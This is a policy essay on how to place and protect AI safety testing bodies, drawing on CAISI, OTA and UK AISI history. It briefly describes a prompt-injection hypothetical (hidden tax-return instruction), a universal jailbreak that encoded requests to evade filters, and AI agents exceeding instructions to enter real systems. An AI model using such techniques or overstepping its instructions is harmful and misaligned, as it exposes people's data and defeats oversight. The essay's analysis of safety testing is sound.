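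Earlier statements explain the reluctance. When an MP asked in April about independent safety assessments before companies develop AI with dangerous offensive abilities, Narayan repeated the government's preference for regulation at the point of use and described the institute's role as building evidence for ministers. In July, just before the change of prime minister, a minister told the House of Lords about a coming "regulation for growth" bill. In September the government declined to back Sobel's separate bill to ban superintelligent AI but said it was exploring narrower action, as Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*.

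Regulating at the point of use makes sense for a tool that reads X-rays or sorts job applications, because a health or employment regulator knows the setting. It works less well for a model that can plan a cyber attack. A criminal who uses the model will ignore the regulator, and if the developer has published the weights, nobody can recall them. A right to test models before release would matter most in those cases, but none of the government's statements promised the institute that right.

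### Scarce experts and unfunded laws

Three bodies need three sets of experts, and most governments can barely staff one. Salvador and colleagues counted 20 to 30 full-time staff at the US centre, and South Korea's institute had six technical evaluators. Ordinary US federal salaries were capped at $195,200 in 2025, while the median software engineer at AI companies earns more than $500,000, according to the same brief. An auditor with the same pay scale and less exciting work would find hiring even harder. But it could borrow a few specialists from universities for each review, and public assessors mainly have to understand test results, which is a more common skill than designing the tests.

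Dividing the work can also lead to duplication. Roll Call describes a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal that would have the Energy Department test advanced AI, and another that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a model shut down. Trahan prefers the Commerce Department, "out in the open where the public can see it". A Senate bill would have the Pentagon create reporting requirements for its large AI contractors (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*).

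If several of these bills passed, a company might have to answer the same questions for several departments, each of which wanted its own engineers and secure computers. Supporters of the fourth view would give each body a different job, but legislators may not keep to even a careful division if every sponsor favours a different department.

Gaps between regulators are as likely as overlaps. At least 13 UK regulators have responsibilities for AI, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*, and the human rights committee found that no single body coordinates them. Some people harmed by AI therefore have nowhere to go for redress.

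Those regulators also told the committee that new legal powers would not be enough without more money. Congress left the Office of Technology Assessment's founding act in force when it defunded the office, and Obernolte's bill authorizes $20 million a year but does not provide it. A statute with specific duties can at least expose a shortfall. If the law required a body to test every leading model within 60 days and it tested only half of them in time, legislators could see how many it had missed.

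## Independence from political direction

Suppose a government has agreed to buy an AI model for its tax office from a domestic company, and the prime minister will announce the deal in three weeks. A public testing body finds that anyone who hides a short instruction in a tax return can make the model reveal other people's records. The company's fix works about half the time. Publishing the finding would embarrass the government and the company, but taxpayers have an interest in knowing about it. Whether they find out in time depends a good deal on where the testing body sits.

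### One unwelcome result in three bodies

If the body is a unit of a ministry, testers who find a flaw in a model tell their director, who tells senior officials, who tell the minister. The company already knows, because it supplied the model and tried to fix the flaw. The minister can hold back the result without forbidding publication, by asking for another round of tests or leaving the draft unanswered until after the announcement. Officials could also rewrite the summary so that it opens with the faults the company has fixed. Unless a law requires publication, none of this breaks a rule, and it puts the minister at risk only if criminals later find the same flaw and an inquiry establishes who knew. A tester who leaks the result risks dismissal, or prosecution if it is classified.

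The same minister could also postpone the contract that afternoon without publishing anything, so a finding can protect people even if the public never sees it.

A parliamentary body might never run the test. If it worked as OTA did, a board of legislators would have to approve the project, and members who support the government could vote against testing the tax office's new model. If the test went ahead, the director would take the draft report to the board, which would include opposition members. The government's allies could vote against release or argue about the wording for weeks, but they could not keep the result from their opponents. Those opponents could raise it in debate, where most democracies give members legal immunity for what they say. A vote to suppress the report would probably draw more attention to it, so it would be safer for the government's allies to weaken the text,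 for example by changing "The model is not fit for this use" to "further work on safeguards would be desirable".

At an arm's-length body, the director and a board of scientists decide on publication, and the ministry receives a copy a few days early as a courtesy. No minister or legislator can stop publication, but they can punish the body afterwards. The ministry can cut the next grant or appoint friendlier board members. If access is voluntary, the company can withhold its next model. The director edits the draft knowing all this. The testers also might not learn of the tax office's plans until the deal is announced.

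All three bodies could reasonably wait for the company to repair the flaw, but outsiders can't easily tell that delay from one that protects the prime minister. The same difficulty arises in the recent history of the US government's testing body.

### The US AI Safety Institute and its successors

On President Biden's instructions, the US Commerce Department created the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 within its National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurement methods and technical standards. In late 2024 the institute and its UK counterpart tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release and published the results. NIST's reputation for careful science gave those results some credibility, but no statute protected the institute from direction by the commerce secretary.

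In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, President Trump's commerce secretary, turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The announcement, listed on the Commerce Department's *AI Safety Institute* page, described the new centre as "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science". Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher to Direct Federal AI Safety Org* (2026). He wanted the centre to "enhance U.S. innovation" in AI as well as evaluate it. Peter Kyle had also used an announcement to rename the UK institute four months earlier, but Lutnick's change went further because it gave the testers a role in promoting the industry they test.

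Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, became the centre's director on Monday 20 April 2026 and had gone by the end of Thursday. Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days on the Job* (2026) relays a Washington Post report in which anonymous sources said the White House had pushed Burns out because officials were worried about the link with Anthropic. The administration was then in a bitter dispute with the company, which had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for every lawful purpose.

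Chris Fall took over the same month and resigned in July. A Commerce official said the appointment had always been temporary, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), but NDTV noted that the administration did not disclose why Fall resigned. Arvind Raman, who had become NIST's director three weeks earlier, became the centre's acting head. The department expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but had not done so by early November.

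Meanwhile the government was restricting public information about the centre's work. On 5 May NIST announced that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to hand over new models for testing before release. *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (Reuters, 2026) reported that the announcement had disappeared from the website less than a week later. Neither the department nor the White House immediately explained why.

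On 2 June Trump signed an executive order directing the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency to build a classified process for assessing models' cyber abilities. The NSA's director would decide when to share the assessments with developers and researchers. A week later the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while the government carried out the order.

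Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the Journal's account, which identified Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, as one of the officials who gave the instruction to pause. This came amid growing concern that advanced models could help people carry out cyber attacks or develop biological weapons. A White House spokeswoman replied, without denying the pause, that the president's AI agenda was "a whole-of-government effort".

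Some members of the president's party objected. Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, wrote to Cairncross and the president's science adviser on 26 June, asking them to let the centre publish its research "to the extent possible" (Budd, 2026). He argued that its reports on the Chinese company DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid unsafe models.

### What the centre still publishes

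The centre kept publishing assessments after June. NIST (2026) released its assessment of a Chinese model, GLM-5.2, on 17 July, and a joint British and American assessment of another, Kimi K3, followed six days later. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that in a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the most capable American models reached step 28.5. In a separate test of 41 software flaws, Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, but it never managed the most serious kind, which the leading models managed 20 times on average.

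NIST also lists a later assessment of GLM-5.3, guidance on handling incidents during training and testing, and a draft on measuring how much extra ability a model gives its user. The Associated Press therefore overstated the change when it wrote in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research. But all the assessments of particular models that NIST has listed since June are of Chinese models.

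Security could explain that pattern. Anyone can download these Chinese models, so an official assessment gives attackers little they could not find out themselves, while a report on an unreleased American model might help them. Politics could also explain it, since no American company would object to a report that puts its models well ahead. Security is a weaker explanation for another omission. The administration's 2025 AI Action Plan directed the centre to study Chinese models for propaganda and censorship and to publish the results where appropriate, but by August 2026 the centre had reportedly stopped publishing those findings.

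Joint testing makes results somewhat harder to withhold, because a government that wants to withhold a joint result must also persuade its partner. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which is also part of the executive, published its own cyber results for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro that summer. Placement within the executive therefore can't by itself explain the American restrictions, which depended on what particular officials wanted.

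### Congress's questions and the White House's new role

MLex's *US Senate Democrats ask White House for clarity on AI model assessment* (2026) reports that a group led by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand asked in August how the administration assessed advanced models and limited access to them. Nine days later, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that studies competition with the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to Lutnick. Khanna (2026) gave him until 1 September to justify the departures of both directors, the deleted web page and the blocked reports.

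Khanna's letter shows that the press reports worried Congress, but it is weak confirmation of them because it cites those same reports as its evidence. It also says the White House ousted Fall, which conflicts with the department's account of a temporary appointment.

The centre then became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), its third name in three years. The White House's executive order of 29 September, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), directed the executive branch to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces 'Super Intelligence Force' to Coordinate US AI Policy*. The new name probably reflects this change in terminology more than a new mission, though "innovation" now comes before "standards".

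On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal AI policy and the government's dealings with industry (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*). A month later the Associated Press, citing two former government officials who spoke anonymously, reported that the centre's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*, 2026).

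The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. In a statement, it mentioned the Force and a report on AI risks that Trump had commissioned from his science advisers. It is therefore unclear whether the centre now reports to the Force or to another office.

Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. An altered finding would be much stronger evidence of interference than a new reporting line, but an informal reporting line would also make alterations harder to detect. If the president formally moved the centre, Congress would know whom to question, whereas a White House official's phone call to a tester about a draft may leave no record.

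Others argue that closeness to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money, which it needs. Congress gives it $10 million a year, about an eighth of the UK institute's budget. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts this year's total closer to $15 million, because it counts half of a two-year loan from a government technology fund.

The UK institute's funding grew after it moved next to the prime minister, which gives the argument some support. In Washington, however, at least one of the officials who reportedly stopped the centre's reports already worked for the president. Closer ties to the president might bring the centre a larger budget but also give those officials more say over what it publishes.

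### Pressure from legislators

Legislators also press experts to change what they write or study. They often do it through letters, votes and budgets, so the evidence is easier to find.

In 2012, complaints from Senate Republicans, who were then in the minority, were enough to make the Congressional Research Service withdraw a paper without a vote. The paper, issued in September, found no link between lower top tax rates and faster economic growth. The Republicans objected to the findings and to wording such as "tax cuts for the rich". The service withdrew the paper within weeks, against the advice of its own economics managers and shortly before a presidential election. After the New York Times reported the withdrawal, the service issued an updated version in December that reached much the same conclusion.

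The Congressional Budget Office withstood stronger pressure. In March 2017 it estimated that a Republican health care bill would leave 24 million more people without insurance within a decade. That July, some House Republicans proposed abolishing the 89-person division that produces such estimates. The Republican-controlled House rejected the proposal by more than two to one. Most members evidently still wanted estimates that both parties would accept, which fits Bimber's argument about the value of serving many clients. The budget office also has an advantage over OTA because no board of legislators votes on whether to release its work.

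OTA's experience shows that the executive can censor a parliamentary body too. In 1987 OTA gave Congress a classified study of President Reagan's missile defence programme. The public version appeared in 1988, after a long Pentagon security review, without three of its chapters. A parliamentary AI tester would face the same obstacle whenever it relied on secret information about weapons, because the officials who classify that information would have a say over what any testing body could publish.

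Political pressure over which topics an agency studies can outlast a dispute over a single report. In 1996 Congress told the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, not to use injury-prevention money to promote gun control. It also cut $2.6 million from the agency's injury budget, the amount spent on firearms research the year before. The law did not forbid research, but officials took it as a warning and mostly stopped funding it. Congress did not provide money specifically for such research again until the 2020 budget. The agency is part of the executive, so keeping an AI safety body out of parliament would not protect it from this kind of pressure.

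An arm's-length placement would not shield a body from political pressure either. In April 2026 Republican leaders of the House Science Committee demanded information about a National Academies report that supported mainstream climate science. *House Republicans target National Academies climate report — again* (Guillén, 2026) reports that the chairman, Brian Babin, questioned the report committee's "composition, objectivity, and funding". Asking who paid for a report is a fair part of legislators' work, but the academies can now expect to need time and lawyers to defend their next report on the subject. They had already published this one, though, and the legislators could only complain about it.

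### Do legal protections work in practice?

Political scientists have examined whether agencies with strong legal protections are freer in practice, mostly by studying European regulators. Fabrizio Gilardi developed a widely used measure of formal independence that scores an agency's founding rules from 0 to 1 under five headings: the status of its head, the status of its board, relations with government and parliament, control over its money and organisation, and regulatory powers.

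In *Delegation in the Regulatory State* (2008), Gilardi used the measure to compare regulators in 17 countries and seven sectors. Governments tended to grant more formal independence where they needed investors to trust them, such as in newly opened telephone and electricity markets, and where they feared that a successor would reverse their policies. The US centre would score close to the bottom because its head has no fixed term, it has no board of its own, and its money comes through NIST.

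Martino Maggetti's *De facto independence after delegation* (2007) then examined what the rules achieve, using 16 agencies in Western Europe. He judged how independent each agency was from politicians in practice by signs such as how often they were in contact, whether politicians influenced the agency's budget and internal organisation, and whether parties controlled appointments. He used fuzzy-set analysis, which gives each agency a degree of membership in groups such as "formally independent" or "independent in practice", then checks whether belonging to one group reliably goes with belonging to another.

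Maggetti concluded that formal independence was neither necessary nor sufficient for independence in practice. Some agencies with strong legal protection had little actual independence, and others had more than their rules provided. An agency's age, the number of political actors who could block a change, and the agency's ties to regulators in other countries all mattered. AI safety bodies have an international network, but they are all young.

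Sixteen agencies are too few to settle the matter, and Chris Hanretty and Christel Koop reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Shall the law set them free?* (2013). They found that formal independence was an important predictor of actual independence, which they judged by the turnover of agencies' leaders. The two results can be reconciled, because a law that protects a director's job can reduce dismissals while leaving ministers free to influence the agency through its budget or frequent conversations.

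Ministers can also influence an agency through their choice of director. In *Credibility Versus Control* (2015), Laurenz Ennser-Jedenastik examined more than 700 senior appointments to over 100 regulators in 16 Western European countries between 1996 and 2013. The more formally independent the agency, the more likely the job was to go to someone with ties to a governing party. Ministers who will not be able to give orders later have good reason to appoint someone who already agrees with them. A fixed term would then protect a loyalist after the government has lost power. This strengthens the case for joint appointment.

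Frequent turnover of directors may be the easiest warning sign to watch for at an AI safety body. In *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks* (1992), Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti compared central banks in 72 countries. In richer countries, stronger legal independence went with lower inflation. In developing countries, legal independence had little relation to inflation, but frequent replacement of the bank's governor went with higher inflation. Directors sometimes leave for ordinary reasons, so a single resignation proves nothing. The US centre lost two directors in three months, which is worrying even if the department's account of Fall's departure is right.

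Recent American cases show how weak a written protection can be when a president tests it. Federal law gives members of the National Science Board, which helps govern the main US funder of basic science, six-year terms, but Trump dismissed all 22 members in April 2026. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described a message from the president's personnel office thanking them for their service. Democratic legislators demanded an explanation and the members' reinstatement, according to E&E News' *Dem lawmakers question Trump firing of science advisers*.

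The Commerce Department also had a written protection, a scientific integrity policy that committed it to guarding against the suppression, delay or alteration of data. The policy was in force when officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing, but it did not prevent the pause. The department removed that commitment on 19 August 2026, according to a letter of 23 September on the website of the Senate Banking Committee (2026).

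The change came a day after the Census Bureau published a disputed report on voting by noncitizens, and nothing indicates that the department had AI testing in mind. But the policy covers all the department's agencies, including NIST, which Wyden (2026) lists among the bodies whose data the public relies on. Putting the old promise in writing did have one benefit, since reporters noticed when it disappeared and senators could ask Lutnick who had decided to remove it.

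## Influence on decisions

A testing body can publish its findings freely and still have no effect on decisions. Supporters of executive placement think closeness to ministers prevents this, and recent events in Britain seem to support them. On Sunday 29 November 2026, the directors of the AI Security Institute wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, about the danger that people could lose control of advanced AI. The next day he read parts of their letter to MPs and called for an international agreement. It is hard to tell whether he would have called for one without the letter.

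### Why influence is hard to trace

Politicians rarely record where their ideas came from. In EPTA's comparison of its members, Germany's parliamentary office, TAB, points out that bills never quote the sources behind them, and that technology assessment competes with many other voices. The UK's POST adds that members of parliament are hard to survey. If a minister reads a report and quietly drops a bad plan, there is no vote or announcement to count.

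A citation does not prove that a report changed anyone's vote, even when both sides in a debate quote it, because legislators often look for evidence after they have made up their minds. In *The Fate of Policy Analysis in Congressional Decision Making* (1985), the political scientist David Whiteman distinguished between congressional committees using analysis to form a position, to refine one, and to defend one they already hold. Carol Weiss interviewed committee staff for *Congressional Committees as Users of Analysis* (1989) and found that they often wanted support for an existing position, though they also learned of problems and got new ideas from analysis.

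European institutes tried to classify the impacts of technology assessment in a joint project called *TAMI*, which led to the 2004 volume that Decker and Ladikas edited. The project defined impact as any change in what the people involved in a debate about technology know, think or do. It also sorted these changes by whether they concerned the technology itself, the social conflict around it, or policy, which gives nine kinds of impact.

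| | Knowledge | Opinions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | People learn what the technical options are and what might follow from each | A subject reaches the political agenda, or people discuss new scenarios | Officials open a further inquiry or set a new direction for policy |
| Society | People learn who disagrees with whom, and why | Opponents rethink their positions or start talking again | Governments try new ways of making decisions or widen the public debate |
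| Policy | People learn how well existing policies work | The debate takes in more options and seems more legitimate | Decision-makers rule out options, adopt an innovation or pass a law |

Within this scheme, *TAMI* listed 20 roles that technology assessment can play, with examples from the participating countries. The scheme helps separate modest claims from ambitious ones, but it can't show what caused a change. It also makes some success almost certain, since somebody learns something from nearly every report. The participating institutes had an interest in a generous definition. *Technology Assessment in Europe*, published by ITAS, the Karlsruhe institute that runs TAB, lists POST, the Danish Board of Technology, TA-SWISS and the European Parliament's STOA among the project's partners.

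### What technology assessment changed

Most of the evidence from Europe concerns knowledge. In a 2009 survey, over 80% of the 50 British parliamentarians sampled had used POST's briefings more than once in the past year. About 220 MPs and 170 peers had asked to receive every briefing. In one round, members of the German parliament suggested close to 70 subjects for TAB to study, and it had room for 12. These figures, which POST and TAB supplied to EPTA themselves, show that legislators wanted the reports but don't show what they did after reading them.

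Bodies that also address the public tend to have stronger effects. National newspapers and late-night talk shows covered the Dutch Rathenau Institute's study of the trade in human body materials. Parliament then held a round table, and a documentary on the sale of babies led the cabinet to adopt an official position. The Norwegian Board of Technology got a project on electronic health care onto the front page of the country's biggest newspaper. It also produced teaching material on privacy that schools in 16 countries adapted, and it reached almost a million pupils without needing a minister's help.

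The fullest list of OTA's effects comes from *In Memoriam* (Houghton, 1995), a statement to the House by Amo Houghton, a New York Republican who was the last chairman of OTA's board. He said that OTA worked for 30 to 60 committees and subcommittees a year and, at its busiest, testified more than once a week. One OTA study of climate change helped Congress evaluate more than 131 pieces of legislation. OTA also took part in debates on the Clean Air Act, the Superfund law on toxic waste and the Energy Security Act of 1980.

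Houghton did not identify a clause in any of those laws that OTA's work had altered, so OTA's part in the debates does not show that it changed their result. He made stronger claims elsewhere, crediting OTA with important changes at the Department of Agriculture and even with having made clear between 1985 and 1990 that the end of centrally planned economies was inevitable. The last claim is a reason to treat the others with caution.

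OTA's staff also estimated how much money it had saved. Clyde Behney, a senior manager, calculated that its advice against public funding for one kind of health screening had saved enough to run the office for 90 years, or about $1.9 billion at its 1995 budget. He estimated that OTA cost less than half a billion dollars over its whole life. Another estimate put the savings from a 1992 report at $14 million, after Congress accepted OTA's advice against new regulation of special care units for the elderly. Both savings estimates assume that governments would otherwise have spent the money, and Behney was defending his own office.

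A decision by Congress in 1983 is better evidence of trust, because it did not depend on anyone's estimate. When Congress changed how Medicare, the public health insurance scheme for older Americans, paid hospitals, it let OTA choose the members of the commission that would advise on the payments and made OTA responsible for overseeing the commission. Congress was unlikely to give that job to an office it considered irrelevant or partisan.

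### Reports that arrived too late

Critics complained that OTA often finished its studies after Congress had already dealt with the subject. Congressional staff had told OTA's internal reviewers in 1993 that its work was often slow, so the complaint was more than an excuse for closing the office.

Defenders replied that committees did not have to wait for the printed report. OTA's analysts briefed staff and testified before they finished their studies, and from 1975, during the energy crisis, they delivered a large study of energy policy in instalments. Defenders also argued that important problems outlast a single Congress. Houghton cited a 1975 report on tanker safety and oil spills, which OTA reissued in 1990 after the *Exxon Valdez* disaster.

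The reply is reasonable for tankers, which change slowly. But the same example shows that an early report may do little good. OTA gave Congress its study of oil spills more than a decade before the *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in 1989, and it was the accident that revived interest in the report.

Testers of AI models have less time to produce results. If a developer gives them a model two weeks before its release, a result in the third week comes too late to prevent harm on the day of release.

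### What the UK institute changed inside companies

The UK AI Security Institute has met that kind of deadline, and its clearest effects are on companies' safeguards. *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, published by Anthropic in September 2025, describes some of these effects. Government testers had found a "universal jailbreak", a technique that gets a model to answer many kinds of forbidden question. It encoded harmful requests so that Anthropic's filters missed them. Anthropic restructured its safeguards in response, rather than blocking only that technique.

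OpenAI published a similar account the same month, *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems*. The UK institute had sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its protections against biological misuse. The company responded to some by fixing its products and to others by retraining the filters that detect dangerous requests.

The *TAMI* scheme classes these as effects on action, and few technology assessment offices can trace a change so directly to a finding. The companies named the testers, the problem and the repair, but they chose which repairs to describe and have little reason to publicise warnings they ignored.

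Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, call the AI Security Institute "highly effective" and credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before models were released. They take that figure from the annual report of the institute's former ministry, and it counts the faults testers found, which may be more than the companies fixed. The institute tested models for two years before it published its first public analysis of trends in its results, the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, so outsiders had little chance to check for themselves at first.

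All of this depends on access to the models, which the institute nearly lost in September 2026. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that the institute would not get to test the two companies' newest models, and that Anthropic had declined for the second time in a month to submit a model. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reported that American officials were also involved and wanted to examine the models first.

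By 12 October the institute was testing the latest generation of models. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) says this followed work with developers and the US government. This is a good argument for placing the body within the executive, because a government could take the matter up with Washington, while a university laboratory would have had to ask its own government to do so. Even so, a company could have released its model during the delay.

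### How ministers used the findings

Ministers have cited the institute's results mainly when urging others to protect themselves. After Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding flaws in software, the technology secretary and the security minister wrote an open letter to business leaders. According to the law firm Wiggin, they told companies that the institute had found Mythos "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than any earlier model. In the letter, they advised companies to get a basic security certificate and sign up for a free warning service. The test gave ministers a judgement from outside Anthropic, which stood to gain from a reputation for powerful models.

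In September 2026, Narayan, the AI minister, cited the institute's estimate of models' growing cyber abilities, but he was also responding to a series of incidents in which AI agents had gone beyond their instructions and, in some cases, got into real computer systems. One incident had happened at the institute itself, and ministers may have learned as much from it as from the institute's tests. Narayan told Parliament that the institute had stopped the relevant work, published an investigation and begun to tighten its controls, including limits on internet access.

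Narayan promised that the institute would supply evidence on whether the country's cyber security rules needed to cover autonomous AI better. He also listed £115 million for two programmes, one on AI and biological threats and the other on responding to incidents involving AI agents. That money came from an existing defence plan, so his statement does not prove that the institute's finding led to the funding. *Kanishka Narayan says countries must harden their defences against AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that three weeks later he was arguing that testing was not enough and that countries must build up their defences.

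The measures of 12 October went a little further. The government would consider using the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which covers essential services such as hospitals and utilities, to deal with the risk that AI systems escape human oversight. It would also look at how to report serious AI incidents and near misses. The institute and the National Cyber Security Centre were working out how the state should respond if AI agents caused a major incident. Narayan told developers not to release systems whose risks they could not control, but the Cabinet Office announced no new power to stop them.

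Ministers therefore listened to the institute and gave it work. But they acted on its findings mostly by strengthening defences, which few people oppose, and left AI companies free to decide what to release.

### The letter to the prime minister

In the four-page letter of 29 November, AI Security Institute directors Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell wrote that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. They were highly uncertain how far this would go and whether AI could eventually build better AI without human involvement, known as recursive self-improvement. They also believed, with great uncertainty, that AI's abilities could grow faster than people's ability to oversee and control them.

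According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), the directors also wrote that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence showed they would be adequate for much more capable systems.

Burnham read two of these passages to the Liaison Committee, which consists of the chairs of the House of Commons' other committees. The passages warn of a danger without proposing what to do about it. The proposals came from Burnham, who put four principles to the MPs:

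- people must be able to control AI, notice when it goes wrong and step in
- developers must tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly
- independent experts must be able to check how developers manage those risks, perhaps from inside the companies
- AI must serve the public good and stay out of the hands of bad actors

He wants the G20 group of large economies to agree a "Manchester Compact" on this basis when Britain chairs it in 2027. According to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), he also created a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and the institute will publish proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami.

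Burnham stated the warning more firmly than the scientists had, telling MPs that the prospect of self-improving AI "has come a lot closer in recent months". News reports attributed those words to the institute, but in the transcript posted in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), they come after the quotation from the letter and are Burnham's own. An adviser who writes privately to a minister can't control which doubts the minister will repeat, though Burnham also read out the directors' main caveat and published the whole letter that afternoon.

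It is unclear how much the letter changed. Burnham attributed his intervention to the institute, the AI companies and talks with other leaders. He had promised in September to put AI at the top of the G20 agenda. The day before the directors wrote, he had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and some people in the industry had been telling the government that it needed to intervene. A cyber attack that appeared to involve AI had just forced the work and pensions department to take services offline. Byrne pointed out that the Commons business committee had published many of the same principles two weeks earlier.

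The further £500 million for testing advanced AI and for cyber defence, mentioned in the Prime Minister's Office announcement, is not good evidence of the letter's influence either, because the Budget had already provided it. The letter's most likely contribution was to give Burnham a scientific authority to quote and a reason to speak that Monday. That affected opinion, and a body without a direct line to the prime minister would have found it hard to do so as quickly. The new committee and the work on standards are actions, but neither obliges an AI company to do anything.

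Barker (2026) suggests in *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* that Burnham could also change his timetable dramatically, judging by his first four months in office. Two days after the committee hearing, Narayan advised people to open a second bank account in case of attacks.

### Bodies with both influence and independence, and bodies with neither

Some bodies close to power have a lot of influence and little independence, and some distant ones have the reverse, as we would expect if the two traded off. The UK institute has a great deal of influence, but a minister can direct and rename it. Austria's Institute of Technology Assessment has no politicians on its board and, in its entry for EPTA, measures its success largely by academic publications, talks and research funds. It says its projects usually can't be linked directly to political decisions, although its work has helped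 to shape national and European research programmes at an early stage.

Other bodies have had both independence and influence. The US Congressional Budget Office has published estimates that embarrassed the party in power, and legislators still plan their bills around them. Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility produces the official economic forecasts, and a statute protects its judgement from ministers. When Liz Truss's government announced large tax cuts in September 2022 without a forecast from the office, the missing forecast was part of the reason investors lost confidence. Parliament later allowed the office to assess major tax and spending plans without a request from the Treasury.

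In 1987 the Danish Board of Technology, a technology assessment body, brought together a panel of ordinary citizens to question experts on genetic engineering. Parliament then kept research on genetically engineered animals out of a national biotechnology programme, as the panel had wanted. The board's distance from politicians may have helped, since neither side could easily claim that the other had chosen the answer.

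Being near the top of government does not guarantee influence. President Nixon's National Goals Research Staff worked in the White House but was short-lived. The US testing centre is part of the executive branch but reportedly had to pause its public reports in 2026. It may still advise officials in private, but it lost much of its ability to speak publicly and did not visibly gain authority.

The two budget offices deliver their findings when somebody has to make a decision, and ignoring those findings has consequences. This advantage has little to do with distance. In Congress, for example, an unfavourable estimate can give members grounds under the budget rules to object to a bill. Accident investigators have a weaker form of the same advantage. When the US National Transportation Safety Board sends a recommendation to the transport secretary, the secretary must reply in writing within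 90 days and give reasons for any refusal.

A government could do something similar for AI by requiring developers to respond in writing to testers' findings before releasing a model, and requiring a minister to tell parliament what the government will do about any serious finding. The UK has no such rule, so Burnham was not obliged to respond to the institute's letter, though he did so within a day.

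## Survival through changes of government

In 1983 Congress trusted the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) enough to let it choose the members of a new Medicare commission. Congress closed the office in 1995, just after Republicans won both chambers for the first time in 40 years. The closures of the Danish and Flemish offices came out of talks between governing and opposition parties, so they are harder than the OTA's to attribute to patrons losing an election.

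### The Office of Technology Assessment, 1995

The new majority wanted to shrink the federal government, beginning with Congress. Its leaders aimed to cut $200 million from a legislative budget of $2.4 billion, according to *On the Edge* (1995), a bulletin from the American Institute of Physics. By March, Senator Connie Mack, the Florida Republican in charge of that budget in the Senate, had said he intended to end OTA's funding. OTA cost about $22 million a year, so closing it would achieve roughly a tenth of the cut.

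The budget bill that reached the House floor in June contained no money for OTA. Amo Houghton, a Republican on OTA's board, proposed keeping a smaller office, with $15 million, inside the Congressional Research Service. The House voted 228 to 201 for his version over a Democrat's more generous one, but then voted 214 to 213 against adding it to the bill. Democrats protested that Republican leaders had ignored two members who were still trying to vote. The leaders agreed to cancel the result, and Houghton's plan passed the next day by 220 to 204, according to AIP's *Office of Technology Assessment Survives First Vote* (1995). Because Republicans held the majority, the plan needed some of their votes to pass.

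The Senate rejected a similar rescue plan by 54 votes to 45, although two senior Republicans, Orrin Hatch and Ted Stevens, had sponsored it, according to AIP's *Senate Votes to Terminate OTA; Action Shifts to Conference Committee* (1995). The Senate's budget committee disliked the House's compromise partly because it thought a merger would harm the research service. AIP's *Recent Developments and Updates* (1995) reports that negotiators from the two chambers agreed on 27 July to close OTA.

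After that, members could save OTA only by voting down the entire budget for Congress. President Clinton vetoed the bill on 3 October, but only because Congress had finished its own budget before most of the others, and he signed a replacement in November. AIP had predicted that he would not fight Congress over how it ran its own affairs, and he did not fight over OTA. A weakness of parliamentary placement is that the separation that keeps a president from interfering with the office also gives the president little reason to defend it.

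Congress set aside $6.1 million for the office's orderly shutdown, according to the Congressional Record. *Congress's Science Agency Prepares to Close Its Doors* (Leary, 1995) reports that staff expected to issue 60 to 65 reports that year instead of the usual 50 or so, some of them as photocopies because there was no time to print them. They had to abandon others, including a study of how to protect the country if terrorists obtained weapons of mass destruction. The office closed on 30 September.

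Ron Packard, who managed the bill in the House, gave duplication as the reason. He praised OTA's staff but argued that the Congressional Research Service and Congress's auditors could do the same work. But according to the research service's account, the Senate committee's own report called the methods and purposes of OTA and the research service "quite different".

Suspicion of bias probably played some part in OTA's closure. In 1988 Senator Jesse Helms called its work on missile defence "pernicious and distorted", and Hennen and Nierling report that many observers consider it decisive that Republicans saw OTA as a tool of the Democrats. But not all Republicans can have held that view, since some voted to save OTA.

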